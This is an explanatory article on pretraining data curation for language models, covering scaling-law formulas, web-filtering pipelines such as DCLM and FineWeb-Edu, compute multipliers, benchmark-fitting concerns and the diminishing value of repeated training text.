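# Pretraining data curation versus more compute: costs, gains and incentives

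## What is pretraining data curation, and how can it be compared with compute?

Large language models learn most of what they know from text that people wrote for other purposes, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of this learning. The model predicts what comes next in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model slightly toward the right answer, repeating this across a very large body of text. Pretraining data curation is the work of preparing that text. It includes selecting and cleaning documents, choosing how much to take from each source, and rewriting documents or creating new ones.

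A developer can also improve a model by spending more on computation (compute), which pays for a larger model, longer training, or both. Money spent on compute cannot be spent on improving the text, so developers need a way to express the value of better text in units of compute.

### Training compute and what it buys

A model's size is its number of parameters, N, the adjustable values that training sets. The amount of text it reads in training is D, counted in tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Compute is counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a simple rule connects the three quantities:

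C ≈ 6ND

The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model from Meta, explains the 6. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP per parameter. The rule leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which are a small share of the total unless passages are very long for the size of the model.

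Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 27,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, at the training speed that *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports for models of this size.

The usual measure of what this compute achieves is the loss. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses. It bears the name of Chinchilla, a model they built to test their conclusions:

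L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the loss that no predictor could remove, because natural text has many reasonable continuations at any point. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. With compute fixed, a larger N forces a smaller D, so there is a best split between them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds it by substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative of the loss to zero. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) states that, with the best split at each level of compute, the loss above E shrinks in proportion to 1/Cᵍ, where g = ab/(a + b).

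The constants need some care, because the original fitting procedure stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. These values make g about 0.18, which means that each doubling of compute takes about 12 percent off whatever loss remains above the floor. Starting from the budget in the example above, and always using the best split, the formula gives:

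| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall in loss from this doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2 × 10²² | 2.068 | |
| 8.4 × 10²² | 2.039 | 0.029 |
| 1.68 × 10²³ | 2.013 | 0.026 |
| 3.36 × 10²³ | 1.990 | 0.023 |
| 6.72 × 10²³ | 1.970 | 0.020 |

Each doubling buys less than the one before and costs twice as much. Per extra FLOP, the third doubling in the table lowers the loss only about a fifth as much as the first. Halving the loss above the floor takes roughly 49 times the compute. (The largest models behind the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so the table extrapolates, most of all in its last row.)

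The best split is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter example has 143, and its predicted loss is 2.084, slightly worse than the 2.068 that the same compute could reach. Developers accept the higher loss because a small model is cheaper to run, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

The Chinchilla formula has no term for the quality of the text. Its constants describe one kind of training data and would differ for another. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) account for quality by changing the last term to B/(DᵇQᵏ), where Q runs from just above 0 for useless text to 1 for perfectly clean text, and k is another constant to fit. If a tenth of the tokens are corrupt, for example, Q is 0.9. Removing documents lowers D and, if they are well chosen, raises Q, so filtering reduces the loss only if the product DᵇQᵏ goes up.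 But Subramanyam and colleagues leave the exact definition of Q to the application, and a corruption rate is hard to define for a web page that is merely dull.

### From web crawl to training corpus

Most pretraining pipelines start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Li and colleagues used everything in that archive from before 2023 to build DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), a test bed for comparing datasets. Their raw pool, the crawled text before filtering, holds 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. They kept about 3.8 trillion of those tokens, or one in 63. Other teams follow much the same steps but change the order and the details.

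A crawled page arrives as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. Text extraction keeps the main text and removes the menus, advertisements and footers around it. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but according to *FLUX* (2026), most large pipelines parse the HTML themselves to have more control over what is kept. Choosing a parser involves a compromise between how clean the text is, how many tokens are kept and how much computing it takes.

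The next step is language detection. A small classifier estimates how likely a document is to be in a given language, such as English, and the pipeline drops documents that score below a threshold. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied the DCLM filters to a random sample of the pool, and the language filter alone left 28.2 percent of the tokens, so much of the discarded text is removed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the writing.

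Rule-based cleaning removes documents that show surface signs of junk. One rule removes documents in which too many lines or phrases repeat, and by itself leaves 45.3 percent of the sample. Another requires at least two occurrences of very common words such as "the" and "with", which lists of product codes tend to lack. All the rules together, including the language filter, leave 13 percent.

Such rules take little compute to run, but they make systematic mistakes. A common one rejects any document in which fewer than 80 percent of the words, or a similar share, contain a letter, on the assumption that the page is garbled. This also rejects pages full of formulas. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a web corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, lowered that threshold to 26 percent and exempted mathematics, science and code from all the rules. Its rules kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion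 documents, while the conventional settings would have kept 12.7 billion.

Removing duplicates can cut more data than any quality filter. CuraWeb began with 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of crawls, and deleting exact copies left 41.4 billion. Repeated text uses up compute and makes the model more likely to memorize passages word for word. Exact copies are easy to remove. A program computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. MinHash finds near-copies by breaking documents into short runs of words and comparing compact signatures of those runs. It can still miss pages that share a template and differ only in the details, like tax calculators for a hundred jurisdictions. Some pipelines therefore also convert each document into a vector that represents its meaning and remove some of the documents whose vectors cluster together.

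The remaining text is grammatical and mostly unique but often still worthless, and rules cannot do much about that. Most pipelines therefore now score each document with a trained classifier. For DCLM, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of the kind of text they wanted, taken from a collection of instructions with answers and from high-scoring posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. The other half were random web documents. They then used the classifier to rank the cleaned pool and kept the top 10 percent.

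A quality filter of this kind measures how closely a document resembles the chosen examples. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that quality has no meaning apart from a task, since there is no general way to rank a proof against a poem or a news article. On this view, whoever picks the examples also picks the task, even if no one states it.

After these steps, 2.1 percent of the sample that Mohri and colleagues filtered was left, compared with 1.6 percent in the full DCLM dataset. Sampling probably explains part of the difference, because a small random sample contains fewer copies of the same page, so removing duplicates deletes less.

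Mixing sets how much of each source the model trains on. Filtered web text is usually the largest part, and developers add sources that a web crawl covers poorly. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. The last step, which not every pipeline includes, is rewriting, also called rephrasing. A language model turns an existing document into a cleaner or more useful form, such as a set of questions and answers. The result is one kind of synthetic data, which is training text that a model has written.

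### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier expresses the value of data curation in units of compute. It is the compute needed to reach a given score with the baseline data, divided by the compute needed to reach the same score with the curated data.

To find the compute multiplier, researchers train models of several sizes on each of the two datasets and plot score against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. They then read off how much compute each curve needs to reach a chosen score, and the ratio of the two amounts is the multiplier. In an invented example, models trained on the raw pool need 4.2 × 10²² FLOP to answer 60 percent of a test correctly and models trained on the filtered text need 1.4 × 10²², so the multiplier is 3. To avoid depending on a single score, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* averages the ratio over many accuracy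 levels that both curves reach.

The same ratio can measure improvements other than data curation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calls it a compute-equivalent gain and applies it to better ways of splitting compute between N and D. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses "compute multiplier" for any improvement of this sort and expresses it in money, so that with a multiplier of 2, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. He also calls such numbers a crude average.

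Curation with a compute multiplier of 2 lowers loss as much as doubling compute does, by 0.029 at the smallest budget and 0.020 at the largest (see the table above). The saving in FLOP instead grows with the budget, because curation reaches the same loss with half the compute. Neither figure includes the cost of the curation itself, which is counted separately.

A multiplier can mislead because it depends on the baseline and the score used. A dataset will look much better beside the raw pool than beside a good earlier filter. Training losses on two different datasets are not comparable, since clean text may be easier to predict, so the comparison has to use the same held-out text or the same tests. Epoch AI also points out in its newsletter that the two curves need not be parallel. A multiplier measured on small models may grow or shrink on large ones, and if the curves cross, it drops below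 1.

*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes curation that reaches the same result sooner (acceleration) from curation that improves the best result attainable with unlimited data (advancement). If curated text takes a model to a score that the baseline never reaches, the ratio is undefined, because no amount of baseline compute can go in the numerator.

Wang and colleagues prove that advancement requires a mismatch between the uncurated training text and the target that a different selection could reduce. If the two already match, the model that fits the training text best also does best on the target, and with enough data no selection can produce a better one. Raw web text and a science exam plainly do not match, so there is room for advancement on such an exam, but whether a given filter achieves it has to be tested.

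### Reliability and benchmark scores

Most comparisons of training data score models by their average result on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. People who want a reliable model usually want something other than a high average score. They may mean that its statements are true, that it answers correctly every time, however the question is worded, or that it does not produce harmful output.

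The average benchmark score can rise while scores on some tests fall. It can also rise because the training text has come to resemble the tests. Researchers who design filters typically try one, look at the benchmark results and adjust, so the tests influence which text is selected even when no test question leaks into the data. *Olmo 3* also reports that small models score no better than chance on many mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, and that noise can obscure small differences.

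These tests only partly measure factual correctness. Many are multiple choice, so a correct answer shows that the model ranked the true option above a few false ones, but not what it would write without the options. When a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, guessing is the best policy, and a model gets no credit for admitting it does not know.

Models with the same average score can differ widely in consistency. If one model always answers the same 80 percent of questions correctly, and another has an 80 percent chance of being right on each attempt at any question, both average 80 percent. Over five attempts at each question, the first model is right every time on 80 percent of the questions, while the second is right every time on only 33 percent.

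The tests mostly don't measure harmful output. Li and colleagues list safety and fairness among the areas DCLM still needs to cover. A classifier that favors clear explanations will pass a clear explanation of how to make a poison as readily as any other, unless its designers score safety separately, as CuraWeb's designers did.

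## How much training compute does quality filtering save?

In controlled experiments, models trained on text selected by a classifier-based quality filter need between a fifth and a half as much training compute to reach a given benchmark score, even when simpler rules have already cleaned the text. Part of that saving comes from selecting text that resembles the benchmarks, and on some benchmarks there is no saving.

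Developers have filtered web text with classifiers since at least GPT-3 in 2020. Two datasets from June 2024, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, set the pattern for current filters because their makers released the data and documented how they built it.

### Building a quality filter

FineWeb-Edu is a dataset of educational web pages from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. To build it, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) started with 15 trillion tokens of web text that they had already cleaned with rules and stripped of many duplicates. Grading every page for educational value with a large language model would have been slow and expensive, so they had one grade a sample and trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades.

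Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5, building up each score as it worked through a list of criteria. The instructions focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that the model would not favor highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of scientific papers.

The small model combines an embedding model, which converts each page into a vector representing its meaning, with a linear regression that predicts the page's grade from that vector. Training changed only the regression, using 410,000 of the graded pages. On the other 50,000, the small model reached an F1 score of 82 percent at identifying passing pages, meaning those that Llama 3 had graded 3 or higher. F1 is high only if most of the pages a filter selects are passing pages and it finds most of the passing pages. Because Llama 3 assigned the grades, the score measures agreement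 with another model.

Penedo and colleagues then ran the small model over the whole dataset and kept every page with a rounded grade of 3 or more. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, about a twelfth of the total. They chose 3 because it gave the best balance between performance on knowledge tests and on other tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

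The DCLM filter is simpler. Its classifier, fastText, scores a document using only its words and pairs of neighboring words. In effect, each word or pair raises or lowers the score by an amount learned from the examples. It can detect the vocabulary and phrasing of an explanation but not whether the explanation is correct.

It still beat more elaborate methods. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on text from several different filters and scored them on 22 tasks, with the scale set so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect accuracy:

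| Filter | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Rules only, no further filter | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages link to most (PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Removal of pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
| Language model judges whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Pages that a small language model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The choice of positive examples matters more than the type of classifier. When the classifier's positive examples were the mix of instructions and Reddit explanations, 7-billion-parameter models scored 41.0. With Wikipedia articles instead, the score was 35.7, slightly below the 36.9 of RefinedWeb, a dataset cleaned by rules alone. With a mix of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, close to what GPT-3's developers had used, it was 37.5. Stricter filtering also helped, since keeping the top 20 percent of documents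 instead of the top 10 percent lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

These results were not obvious beforehand. Wikipedia looks like an excellent model of good text, and Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality were of little use in picking training data. They chose their filter by trying candidates and comparing benchmark scores.

### Savings in controlled experiments

Penedo and colleagues measured the effect of the educational filter by training models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset, changing only the data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, the score rose from 33 percent with plain FineWeb to 37 percent with FineWeb-Edu. Guessing among MMLU's four options earns 25 percent, so the margin over guessing grew by half, from 8 points to 12. On ARC, a test of grade-school science, the score rose from 46 to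 57 percent.

The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after training on 38 billion tokens. A model of the same size trained on Matrix, the best rival public dataset in the comparison, needed about 300 billion tokens to reach the same score, and therefore about 8 times as much compute. But MMLU is close to the best case for a filter that selects educational text.

Li and colleagues compared the two filters directly, using 7-billion-parameter models and their own set of tasks. A model trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9, while one trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1. Two filters that are both considered good can therefore differ by more than a factor of 2 in the compute needed to reach the same score.

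*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, by researchers at Apple, has the fullest measurement. They used a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which selects text directly by its similarity to benchmark questions instead of adjusting a filter by trial and error.

BETR converts benchmark questions and 10 million sample pages into embeddings. For each of the more than 14,000 questions, it ranks all the sample pages by similarity to that question, and a page's score is its best rank for any question. A page about volcanoes can therefore score well if it is very close to one question about volcanoes, however far it is from the rest. BETR then trains a fastText classifier to tell the top 10 percent of these pages from the others, and uses it to score the entire dataset. All the questions come from the benchmarks' training sets, not their test sets.

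The researchers trained 53 models on each dataset, more than 500 in all, with budgets from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. The text came from the rule-cleaned DCLM data and from Nemotron-CC, a web dataset that also contains 1.9 trillion tokens of rephrased text. For each dataset, they fitted a Chinchilla-type formula that predicts accuracy on ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, from model size and the number of training tokens. They then compared the datasets at the best split of compute between model size and tokens.

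| Source text | BETR's multiplier over the DCLM classifier | BETR's multiplier over no classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DCLM, cleaned by rules | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Nemotron-CC | 2.5 | 4.7 |

Across both sources, BETR's multiplier over the DCLM classifier averages 2.1. Dividing the last column by the middle one gives a rough multiplier for the DCLM classifier over no classifier, about 2.6 on the first source and 1.9 on the second. An ordinary quality filter therefore reaches the same average score with 38 to 53 percent of the compute, and BETR needs 21 percent. These figures exclude savings from earlier cleaning steps, because the text in the "no classifier" runs had already gone through them. The Apple team also found that larger models do better with milder filtering, so the right strictness depends on the compute budget.

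The compute saved varies widely between tests. On Nemotron-CC, BETR's compute multiplier over no classifier was 10.4 for the easier half of ARC and 5.2 for MMLU, but 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The Apple team suggests that filtering helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents. For example, only some pages contain a given fact about photosynthesis, while almost any page gives some practice with pronouns.

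The same pattern is starker in longer runs, in which the team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens. On the DCLM source, the DCLM classifier raised the average over the ten tests from 63.3 to 64.8 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from MMLU, which rose by 8.5 points, and the two halves of ARC, which rose by 3.6 and 3.0. The other seven tests barely changed when taken together, and TriviaQA fell from 43.8 to 43.4 percent. The filter therefore saved a great deal of compute for exam questions in school subjects but almost none for the other seven tests.

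Larger multipliers often come from comparisons between different developers' models. Li and colleagues report that their best 7-billion-parameter model performs about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on their tasks with 6.6 times less training compute. That figure is a fair description of the difference in training compute, but it cannot be credited to the filter. Li and colleagues also added code and mathematics to the training text, used a special mix near the end of training and averaged two versions of the model. Meta made many choices of its own that were unrelated to filtering.

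### How much past progress came from data

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The usual estimates count all improvement that added compute does not explain, so they can include better data as well as better model designs and training methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

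Anson Ho, who co-wrote that estimate, now argues in Epoch AI's newsletter that most of the progress may come from data. Ho's best guess for the current rate of progress is a factor of 10 per year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought about a million-fold saving in compute, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Over the same period, developers moved from nearly uncurated web text to heavily processed text aimed at the tasks they cared about, and leading companies came to spend billions of dollars on data. Ho is not fully convinced, though. Some estimates tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress.

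A rival explanation is that some changes in model design save more compute the larger the model, so savings grow with budgets even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by comparing small versions of the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. They found that the transformer's advantage widens with compute. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they accounted for a 3,360-fold saving out of the 22,000-fold total, most of it from the switch to transformers. Better data might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap.

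The 6.5 figure is too uncertain to be an upper limit on what data contributed. If the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement is off by a quarter, the explained saving could be as low as 485-fold, which would leave a gap of about 45-fold, or as high as 35,860-fold, which would leave no gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets. They took a rough figure of at most 3 from earlier work, mainly because most of the older web datasets that Li and colleagues tested were within a factor of 3 of one another. One of the co-authors has since cautioned that the paper does not claim data must fill the gap. The paper measures progress by loss, and how loss relates to performance on actual tasks is poorly understood.

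In 2026 two researchers measured how much compute newer datasets and model recipes save. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a public dataset and a public recipe (a model design with its training settings). They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for replacing the recipe.

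The researchers estimate that changing both together gives a 1.57-fold gain per year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate figures of 12.0 and 3.7. The 12.0 also reflects differences between the datasets other than filtering. The 2019 dataset held only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the 2025 dataset draws on far more of the web and uses a filter trained to predict which text will improve a model.

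The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a mixed dataset that includes scientific papers, patents and court opinions, did much worse than the 2019 dataset. The researchers think its specialist documents helped little with everyday multiple-choice questions. Different tests could easily have reversed that result.

Much of the dispute arises because estimates use different measures of progress. Better-chosen text can greatly improve a model's answers to exam questions without much effect on the loss, so estimates based on loss tend to attribute a small share of progress to data, while those based on test scores attribute a large share. There is good evidence that data has mattered more than model design for test scores at small scale. The evidence is much weaker for the largest models, which use more than a million times the compute of this experiment. Some model improvements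 only help at that size, and others mainly keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that a small experiment cannot show.

### Does a filter only fit the text to the tests?

Because designers tune their filters to benchmark scores, the compute saving may be real for those tests and worth much less for anything else.

Test questions that slip into the training text, the most basic form of this worry, do not explain the gains. Li and colleagues deleted passages in their dataset that matched questions and answers from MMLU, then trained a new 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 52.7 percent on MMLU, compared with 51.8 before the deletion. The same check on HellaSwag gave 78.4 percent, compared with 77.9. The Apple team likewise found that removing overlaps with the tests made almost no difference.

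Resemblance between the training text and the tests is harder to rule out, and Apple's BETR experiments show that it can strongly affect scores. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on text selected to resemble MMLU alone scored 53.0 percent on MMLU and 50.8 percent on HellaSwag. A model of the same size, trained with the same compute on text selected to resemble HellaSwag alone, scored 61.5 percent on HellaSwag but 28.7 percent on MMLU, barely better than guessing.

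The team then tried a fairer test. They targeted BETR at 39 other benchmarks and scored the resulting models on the original ten, which had played no part in selecting the text. On the DCLM source, the average rose from 63.3 percent with no classifier to 65.0, compared with 66.5 when the filter targeted the ten benchmarks directly. On Nemotron-CC it rose from 64.9 to 66.6, compared with 67.5. So the filter kept between half and two thirds of its gain on benchmarks it had not targeted. Performance on the ten improved reliably only once the filter targeted more than about five other benchmarks.

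Models trained on data selected to target the ten standard tests did worse on the 39 others, averaging 44.2 percent compared with 46.3 percent for models trained with the ordinary DCLM filter. A developer who looked only at the ten standard tests would have chosen the dataset that does worse on the other 39. Those 39 are also benchmarks, so doing well on them does not show that a filter helps with work that no benchmark resembles.

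Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined what classifier filters select. They trained filters on several sets of high-quality examples, applied each filter at different levels of strictness, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the selected text. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on the easier half of ARC. If the gain came from finding text like the high-quality examples, the models should also have become better at predicting those examples. For most of the example sets, they improved at first but got worse as the filter became stricter. For two of the sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

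The explanation lies in what the classifier computes. An ideal classifier gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_H(x) / (p_H(x) + p_W(x))

where p_H(x) is how likely the document is among the high-quality examples and p_W(x) is how likely it is in the general web crawl. The ranking therefore depends only on the ratio of the two. Suppose that how-to pages make up 20 percent of the examples and 10 percent of the crawl, and that lecture notes make up 2 percent of the examples and 0.1 percent of the crawl. The ratio is 2 for how-to pages and 20 for lecture notes. A strict filter keeps the lecture notes and drops the how-to pages, although how-to pages are ten times as common among the examples. A model trained on the result will be good at lecture notes and worse at predicting a typical example.

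Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by sorting one set of examples by the classifier's score. As the filter got stricter, models steadily improved on the top tenth of the examples, which were also the closest to the ARC questions, and got much worse on the bottom tenth. In another experiment, they filtered the web crawl once, treated the result as a new and very large set of high-quality text, and used it to filter the crawl again. Training on the twice-filtered text gave 53.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50.1 percent for training directly on the high-quality text that the filter was supposed to imitate.

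Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a stricter definition of quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner one should do better even at predicting the dirtier one, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirty on purpose by shuffling the words in some documents, but it did not hold for the classifier's rankings. They conclude that this kind of filtering should "only be seen as a way to better align with downstream evaluations."

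That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Their models were small, most of their tests used a single benchmark, and BETR also improved results on tests it had not targeted. But the objection's main point still holds. FineWeb-Edu shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. Models trained on it predict Wikipedia, academic papers and code better than models trained on plain FineWeb, but predict general web pages, Reddit and Twitter worse. The filter reduced the share of text about business, law, entertainment and travel.

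### Claims from a curation company

The largest savings on record come from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. These savings are for vision-language models, which take images as well as text, so they are only indirect evidence about text pretraining. DatologyAI's chief executive, Ari Morcos, described two easily confused comparisons in a 2026 talk, *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*.

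In the first, the company trained the same model on the same kind of data with and without its curation, keeping everything else fixed. Curation raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points. This is the right design for measuring the effect of data, although the result comes from the company selling the service. The result is also a difference in accuracy at equal compute, so it doesn't measure how much compute curation saves.

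The second comparison is with Qwen3.5-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Morcos said that DatologyAI's model came within about one point of it with 145 times less training compute, and *20/20 Vision Language Models* (Joshi, 2026) puts the advantage at up to about 150 times. The two models differ in much more than data. DatologyAI's training run used about 25 billion tokens to connect a vision model to a text model, rather than building every part from scratch. Alibaba trained its model for many uses beyond the benchmarks in this comparison. The 145-fold difference in compute may be accurate, but there is no way to tell how much of it is due to curation.

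DatologyAI's claims for text models have the same weakness. Morcos reported slightly better results than another company's model, Alibaba's Qwen3, on a multilingual version of MMLU with about one-eighth of the compute. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the work, because companies have a commercial reason not to publish their most valuable curation methods, as Morcos acknowledged.

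## Does filtering still help when compute is plentiful?

Filtering probably still helps in today's largest training runs, but the best filter removes less text as compute grows. In small experiments where compute was abundant relative to the text, models trained on the unfiltered web crawl eventually beat models trained on any of five filtered versions.

A strict filter leaves little text. The best 10 percent of Nemotron-CC comes to about 630 billion tokens, while developers commonly train production models on 15 trillion or more. To reach 15 trillion with only that text, a developer would have to repeat it about 24 times, and a model learns less from a passage with each repetition. A looser filter adds new text, but of lower quality. Which option is better depends on how fast repeated text loses its value.

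### The value of repeated text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs (full passes over the training text). They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of training tokens, D, with D′, the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect:

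D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. For small R, D′ is almost equal to the number of tokens processed. As R grows, D′ levels off at U × (1 + R*), so repeating a text can never make it worth more than about 16 times its length.

Suppose a crawl has 10 trillion tokens and a filter keeps the best 1 trillion. The table applies the formula to both datasets. The last column gives the break-even value. The two datasets tie if a filtered token is worth that many times as much as an unfiltered one.

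| Tokens processed | Filtered text | Full crawl | Break-even value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 trillion | 10 epochs, worth 7.8 trillion | 1 epoch, worth 10 trillion | 1.3 |
| 40 trillion | 40 epochs, worth 14.9 trillion | 4 epochs, worth 37.2 trillion | 2.5 |
| 160 trillion | 160 epochs, worth 16.0 trillion | 16 epochs, worth 104.8 trillion | 6.6 |

If filtered tokens are worth three times as much as unfiltered ones, the filter wins at 10 and 40 trillion tokens and loses at 160 trillion. With unlimited training, the break-even value approaches 10, the ratio of the two datasets' sizes. (The example assumes that R* is the same for both datasets and that quality works as a fixed multiplier.)

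Repeating data a few times barely raises the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion tokens. But the formula cannot represent harm from repetition, because D′ never falls as R rises. In practice, models trained on the same text too many times memorize it and get worse at predicting other text.

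Two studies from 2026 dispute that R* is a constant, but they disagree about how the value of repeated text varies. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proposed compute-data scaling laws, in which R* depends on model size and on the number of fresh tokens per parameter. In fits to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, R* shrank as either quantity grew. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted R* is about 14 for a 30-million-parameter model and about 4 for a 600-million-parameter one.

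Qin and colleagues use this to classify training as compute-bound when further passes over the text still lower the loss, data-bound when only new text would, and model-bound when only a larger model would. As R* shrinks, the compute-bound range narrows, so a large model that already has plenty of text gains little from seeing it again. Extrapolating to larger models, they recommend four epochs for a model of about 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio, and fewer for bigger models or more text.

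Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found the opposite effect for tokens per parameter. They trained models of each size on different amounts of fresh text to find how much gave the same loss as a given repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one at every budget. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300. Model size hardly affected this.

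Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to method. Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repeated text from a fitted formula. Where more text barely lowers the loss, a tiny error in that formula becomes a large error in the inferred amount of text. Chai and Xiong avoided this problem by measuring the value directly, so their result is probably more reliable within the range they tested. However, their main set of models stopped at 361 million parameters, and they used one training recipe throughout.

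Their work also helps explain why some earlier studies found that larger models tolerate less repetition. When the amount of unique text stayed fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew along with the model, the best number barely changed. A developer who trains ever larger models on the same filtered dataset is keeping the amount of text fixed, and so can repeat it fewer times with each generation.

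### Matching the filter to the budget

Doubts about strict filtering are older than the current filters. In the 2021 paper *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao found that filtering web text aggressively could make a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao suspected that the filter's score was a proxy for quality and stopped tracking it when the filtering was too strict.

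Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the best filter also depends on the compute budget. They studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Their pool held 128 million image-caption pairs, of which a standard filter kept about 10 percent. After processing 128 million pairs, counting repeats, models trained on the filtered data scored an average of 7.5 percentage points higher across 18 tests than models trained on the whole pool. After about 450 million, the models trained on the whole pool scored higher. By then, the models trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times. When the researchers varied a filter's strictness, the strictest setting did best in the shortest training runs and worst in the longest.

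Goyal and colleagues describe this with a half-life. In their model, the error after n samples is a × nᵇ + d, where b is negative and a more negative b means more useful data. After k repetitions, b shrinks to b × (1/2)^(k/τ), where τ is the number of repetitions that halves it. A small, excellent pool therefore starts with a more negative b than a large, mediocre one but loses its value sooner. The 35-fold repetition at the crossing can't be used to predict the crossing for text, because CLIP models learn by comparing pairs with one another. The number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size, so the crossing may come later even for larger image collections.

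Strict filtering held up better for language models. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with the pool it was drawn from, which was RefinedWeb text cleaned by rules. A classifier selected the top tenth of that pool to make DCLM-Baseline. At several compute budgets, ten epochs of training on DCLM-Baseline gave a higher average score across 22 tasks than one epoch on the whole pool.

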